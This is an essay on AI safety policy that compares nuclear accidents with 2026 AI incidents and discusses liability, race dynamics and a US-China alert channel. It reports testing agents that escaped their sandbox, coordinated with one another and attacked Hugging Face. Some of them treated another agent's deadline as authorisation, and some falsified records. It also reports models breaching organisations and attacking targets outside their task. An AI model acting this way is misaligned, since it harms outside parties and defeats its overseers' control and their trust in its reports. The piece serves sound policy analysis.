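Limiting a rival's access to chips may slow it down, but it can't stop a company with plenty of chips from losing control of its own model. Governments could make a safety regulator responsible for preventing such accidents and have diplomats, customs officers and spies work to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, much as they do with nuclear technology. This division works only if governments can tell an accident from an attack, and if measures against one don't increase the risk of the other.

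### Nuclear accidents with military causes

Accidents and attacks are mostly separate problems in nuclear technology. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima had nothing to do with weapons. But two serious accidents in 1957 happened at plants that made plutonium for weapons. In September, a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the Soviet plant near Kyshtym, after its cooling failed and the waste dried out. The authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area over the next two years and did not publicly admit the accident until 1989.

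Eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. Britain had built the reactor to make plutonium and was also using it to make tritium for a hydrogen bomb. The government wanted to test the bomb before an international ban could prevent it. Engineers had trimmed metal from the fuel casings to increase the reactor's output, which reduced its safety margin. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report, partly because he feared it would harm his attempt to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States.

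Chernobyl was a civilian power station, but Soviet engineers developed its reactor design, the RBMK, from reactors that made plutonium for bombs. The ministry responsible for the design also ran the weapons programme. Inserting the control rods to stop the reactor could briefly increase its power, a dangerous fault that engineers noticed at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. In a 1992 report, INSAG-7, the IAEA's safety advisers concluded that nobody had properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. Secrecy was common throughout Soviet industry, so the military connection probably explains only part of this failure.

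War can also expose a civilian reactor to attack or capture. Russian forces captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022, after fighting that set fire to a building on the site. Its six reactors have produced no electricity since that September, but their fuel still needs cooling. By October 2025 the plant had lost all outside power ten times, once for about a month, and had to rely on diesel generators. Loss of power led to the meltdowns at Fukushima, but Zaporizhzhia's fuel has been cooling for years, which gives operators much more time to respond. Russia and Ukraine blame each other for attacks on the site.

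In all these cases, soldiers or weapons makers raised the risk of an accident or helped hide its causes. No accident has ever caused a nuclear attack. The closest the world has come is a false alarm, and people still had to decide whether to fire.

### When an AI accident takes the form of an attack

An AI system can attack someone without a person ordering it to. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and break into practice software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

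The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. METR thinks many of these agents had impossible tasks and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test scored their work. They had misunderstood the scoring, so the attack did not improve their results. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

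Some agents recognised that they had no permission to attack another company, and a few refused to take part. One hesitated until another agent sent it a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that message as authorisation.

The events before the attack resemble a reactor accident. As at Davis-Besse and Ignalina, people had seen the warning signs, but the information had not reached those who needed it. An OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They treated the outage as a security problem, closed the gaps they knew about and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI also had monitoring software that it thinks would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running the software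 on these tests.

However, AI agents can persuade other agents to join them, and nothing similar happens in a reactor accident, even when one flood disables several generators. By sharing discoveries and dividing up the work, the agents achieved things that METR thinks they could not have achieved alone. They also interfered with the evidence, and METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, a badly designed indicator misled the operators by accident.

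METR's inquiry had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of activity and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), one of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

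The UK AI Security Institute looked for similar behaviour in a simulation, using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's hacking filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, which worked by tampering with software the targets would get from a supplier.

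AI safety cases usually lack a measured rate of failure. The British test provides one, but it applies only to that simulation, with those filters off. OpenAI found in one of its own tests that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. An engineer who used 29.2 per cent in an event tree for the public product would probably overestimate the risk by a lot, and using the ChatGPT figure for an internal test would underestimate it.

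### Who is responsible

OpenAI (2026) first called the Hugging Face attack a "security incident during model evaluation". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called it "the first autonomous agent cyber attack", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build defences, and for the details of the hack so that others could study it.

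| Event | What people intended | How to class it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | A hacking test in a closed environment | An accident that took the form of an attack |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | Security tests, which somebody had set up wrongly | An accident, with human error in the set-up |
| Astra attacks targets in the British simulation | A test of what the model would do | A warning, since it harmed nobody |
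| A criminal orders a model to do the same to a hospital | Harm | An attack |

The first two count as accidents because no person intended the harm, even though the agents pursued the break-ins on purpose. Criminal law also depends on whether a person intended the act. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins says the law on AI hacking is unclear because hacking a website is a crime only if done knowingly. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the main intrusion ended.

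Civil law offers a victim a better route, since they could argue that OpenAI was careless. The missed warnings and the unused monitoring software would support this argument. Strict liability, as in the Price-Anderson Act, would make the victim's case even easier. Strict liability also seems fairer to a company like Hugging Face, which had no part in the test and no way to inspect it.

Finding the cause may matter more than assigning blame. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but OpenAI's experience in July shows why it is worthwhile. Its staff repaired the security flaws after the outage, but the agents found new ones because their tendencies had not changed. Better training alone would not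 have been enough either, because a single agent that ignored it could still have escaped through the original flaws. Reactor safety and nuclear security can have different inspectors, but an AI company needs both kinds of expertise on the same investigation.

The confusion could also help people who intend harm. A government caught using AI agents for spying could say that a test had gone wrong. After July 2026, that claim would be believable. Similarly, Stuxnet made sabotage at a nuclear plant look like faulty equipment.

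### How competition makes accidents more likely

Windscale's engineers reduced their safety margin because Britain was in a hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple model to show how the same pressure could affect AI developers who all want to avoid disaster.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety work slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

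Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. If the weaker team accepts defeat, it can expect s × (1 − e), where s is the leader's safety level. It can also win by cutting its own safety to just below s minus the leader's advantage in capability, and can then expect almost exactly that amount. Cutting safety becomes worthwhile once s is greater than the lead divided by e. The safest result that neither team has a reason to change is therefore:

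s = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The weaker team gets 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) if it loses and at most 0.2 (0.4 − 0.2) if it cuts safety to win. If the leader were any more careful, the weaker team would overtake it.

| Lead | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90 per cent |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 per cent |
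| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | None |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | None |

Both teams in the second row would much rather see the other succeed than have a disaster, yet a disaster is more likely than not. Developers may therefore not be careful enough even if nobody wants an accident. The last row is more encouraging, because even closely matched teams can be safe if they hardly mind losing to each other.

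Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. In their model, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Inspections that revealed only how close two rivals were could therefore make both less careful. If inspections let each side check the other's safety work, both might become more careful because they could agree to slow down together, but the model doesn't allow for such agreements.

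It also assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything and each team chooses its safety level once, knowing exactly how much risk this involves. Real developers release many AI models, learn from their failures and have to worry about courts, customers and regulators. A company could lose business over an accident much smaller than the disaster in the model, which gives it a reason to be careful even if its rivals are close.

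### What the pauses of 2026 show

The AI companies' behaviour after the July attack fits the model only partly. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It says the security work caused significant costs and delays. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

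In September another OpenAI agent got around limits on internet access during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the wider pause in training that followed. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests.

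In the model, a company with close rivals would not have paused unless the companies hardly minded losing to each other. OpenAI probably paused because its agents had broken into its own systems as well as Hugging Face's, and because stopping for a few weeks would do little to weaken its position.

But competitors did not wait for OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. That month, Dario Amodei called on the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and Sam Altman agreed that it needed to slow down in some form. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

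Anthropic's earlier safety policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change follows the same logic as the race model, in which teams that strongly mind losing to each other are safe only when one of them has a large lead.

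The 2026 pauses are good evidence that companies will stop for a while after a failure in their own systems, but much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year because of a danger that had not yet harmed anyone. Safeguards can also make risky systems arrive sooner, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz summarises. OpenAI's new monitoring is an improvement, but it also allows training to restart.

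### What nuclear rivals shared

Rival countries might cooperate to prevent accidents even while they compete over weapons. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines cases in which the United States did or did not share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He argues that sharing depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other.

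Coded locks for nuclear weapons were simple enough to share during the Cold War. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described them in a public speech, hoping the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The idea alone was enough for Soviet engineers to design their own locks without seeing an American warhead, and the Americans gave away nothing that would make Soviet weapons more powerful.

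More complex safety technology is part of the weapon, so explaining it can reveal how the weapon works. Protecting nuclear material is also hard to teach from a distance, because specialists need to see the buildings and work with the guards. American and Russian laboratories worked together in this way after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States also paid for safer containers and railway wagons for moving Russian warheads. Most of the cooperation ended in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

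China had less help. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to nuclear safety and security and was eager to learn. American and Chinese laboratories began working together in the 1990s, and in 1998 they demonstrated ways to protect and account for nuclear material at a site in Beijing. The following year a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the programme stopped. Some cooperation on civilian nuclear security later resumed, but the episode suggests that a dispute about weapons can stop work on accidents even when both sides find that work useful.

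In May 1989, three years after Chernobyl, reactor operators from East and West met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members report problems to each other and send experts to review each other's plants. Cooperation was easier for them because, like the American utilities after Three Mile Island, they all stood to lose from an accident at anybody's plant, and a Soviet power station rarely competed with an American one for customers. AI companies also stand to lose from an accident at any one of them, but they compete with each other for customers.

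Ding's two conditions also help separate what AI rivals could share from what they probably wouldn't. A company could advise a competitor to run monitoring software during internal tests without giving away much, but explaining how it trains a model to stay within its task would reveal far more. OpenAI invited METR in but let it publish only 30 extracts of the agents' original reasoning, to protect OpenAI's intellectual property, and a Chinese investigator could expect even less.

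### The channel between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have started with something simpler, a way to warn each other. In their first attempt, in 2024, American officials went to Switzerland to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side treated this as an academic concern and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks about an emergency channel revived in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

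In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept export controls, which had taken over the 2024 talks, out of the discussion. Days later both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI. Neither government had said when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

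Nuclear powers have made similar arrangements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. After Chernobyl, many countries signed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Officials could usually recognise the events these agreements required them to report.

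An AI incident is harder to define. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The July attack shows how an accident could look like a deliberate attack to its victim. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China, thinks the planned US-China channel would likely be used if an agent from one country gained unauthorised access to computers in the other. He says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

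Reporting rules would not help if a company didn't know what its agents had done. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its agents until 20 July. If the agents had attacked a Chinese hospital instead, Chinese officials might have spent nine days investigating an attack from American computers before the American government could tell them anything. A warning that late could have sounded like an excuse. A foreign victim is a realistic possibility, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

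A channel would still be useful in such a case. Chinese officials could ask whether an American company was running tests, and the American government could order the company to stop. Both sides would need people who can trace the agents quickly, and China would need enough trust to believe the answer.

By mid-November the US-China alert channel was still unfinished. Bessent said the two countries were establishing it and expected to exchange advice on testing advanced models, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described it as under development.

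Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. Four days later Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. He also said American companies must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

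According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the Shenzhen talks included the agreement. Even if both leaders kept to it, the agreement would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents belonged to a company and no military commander was involved.
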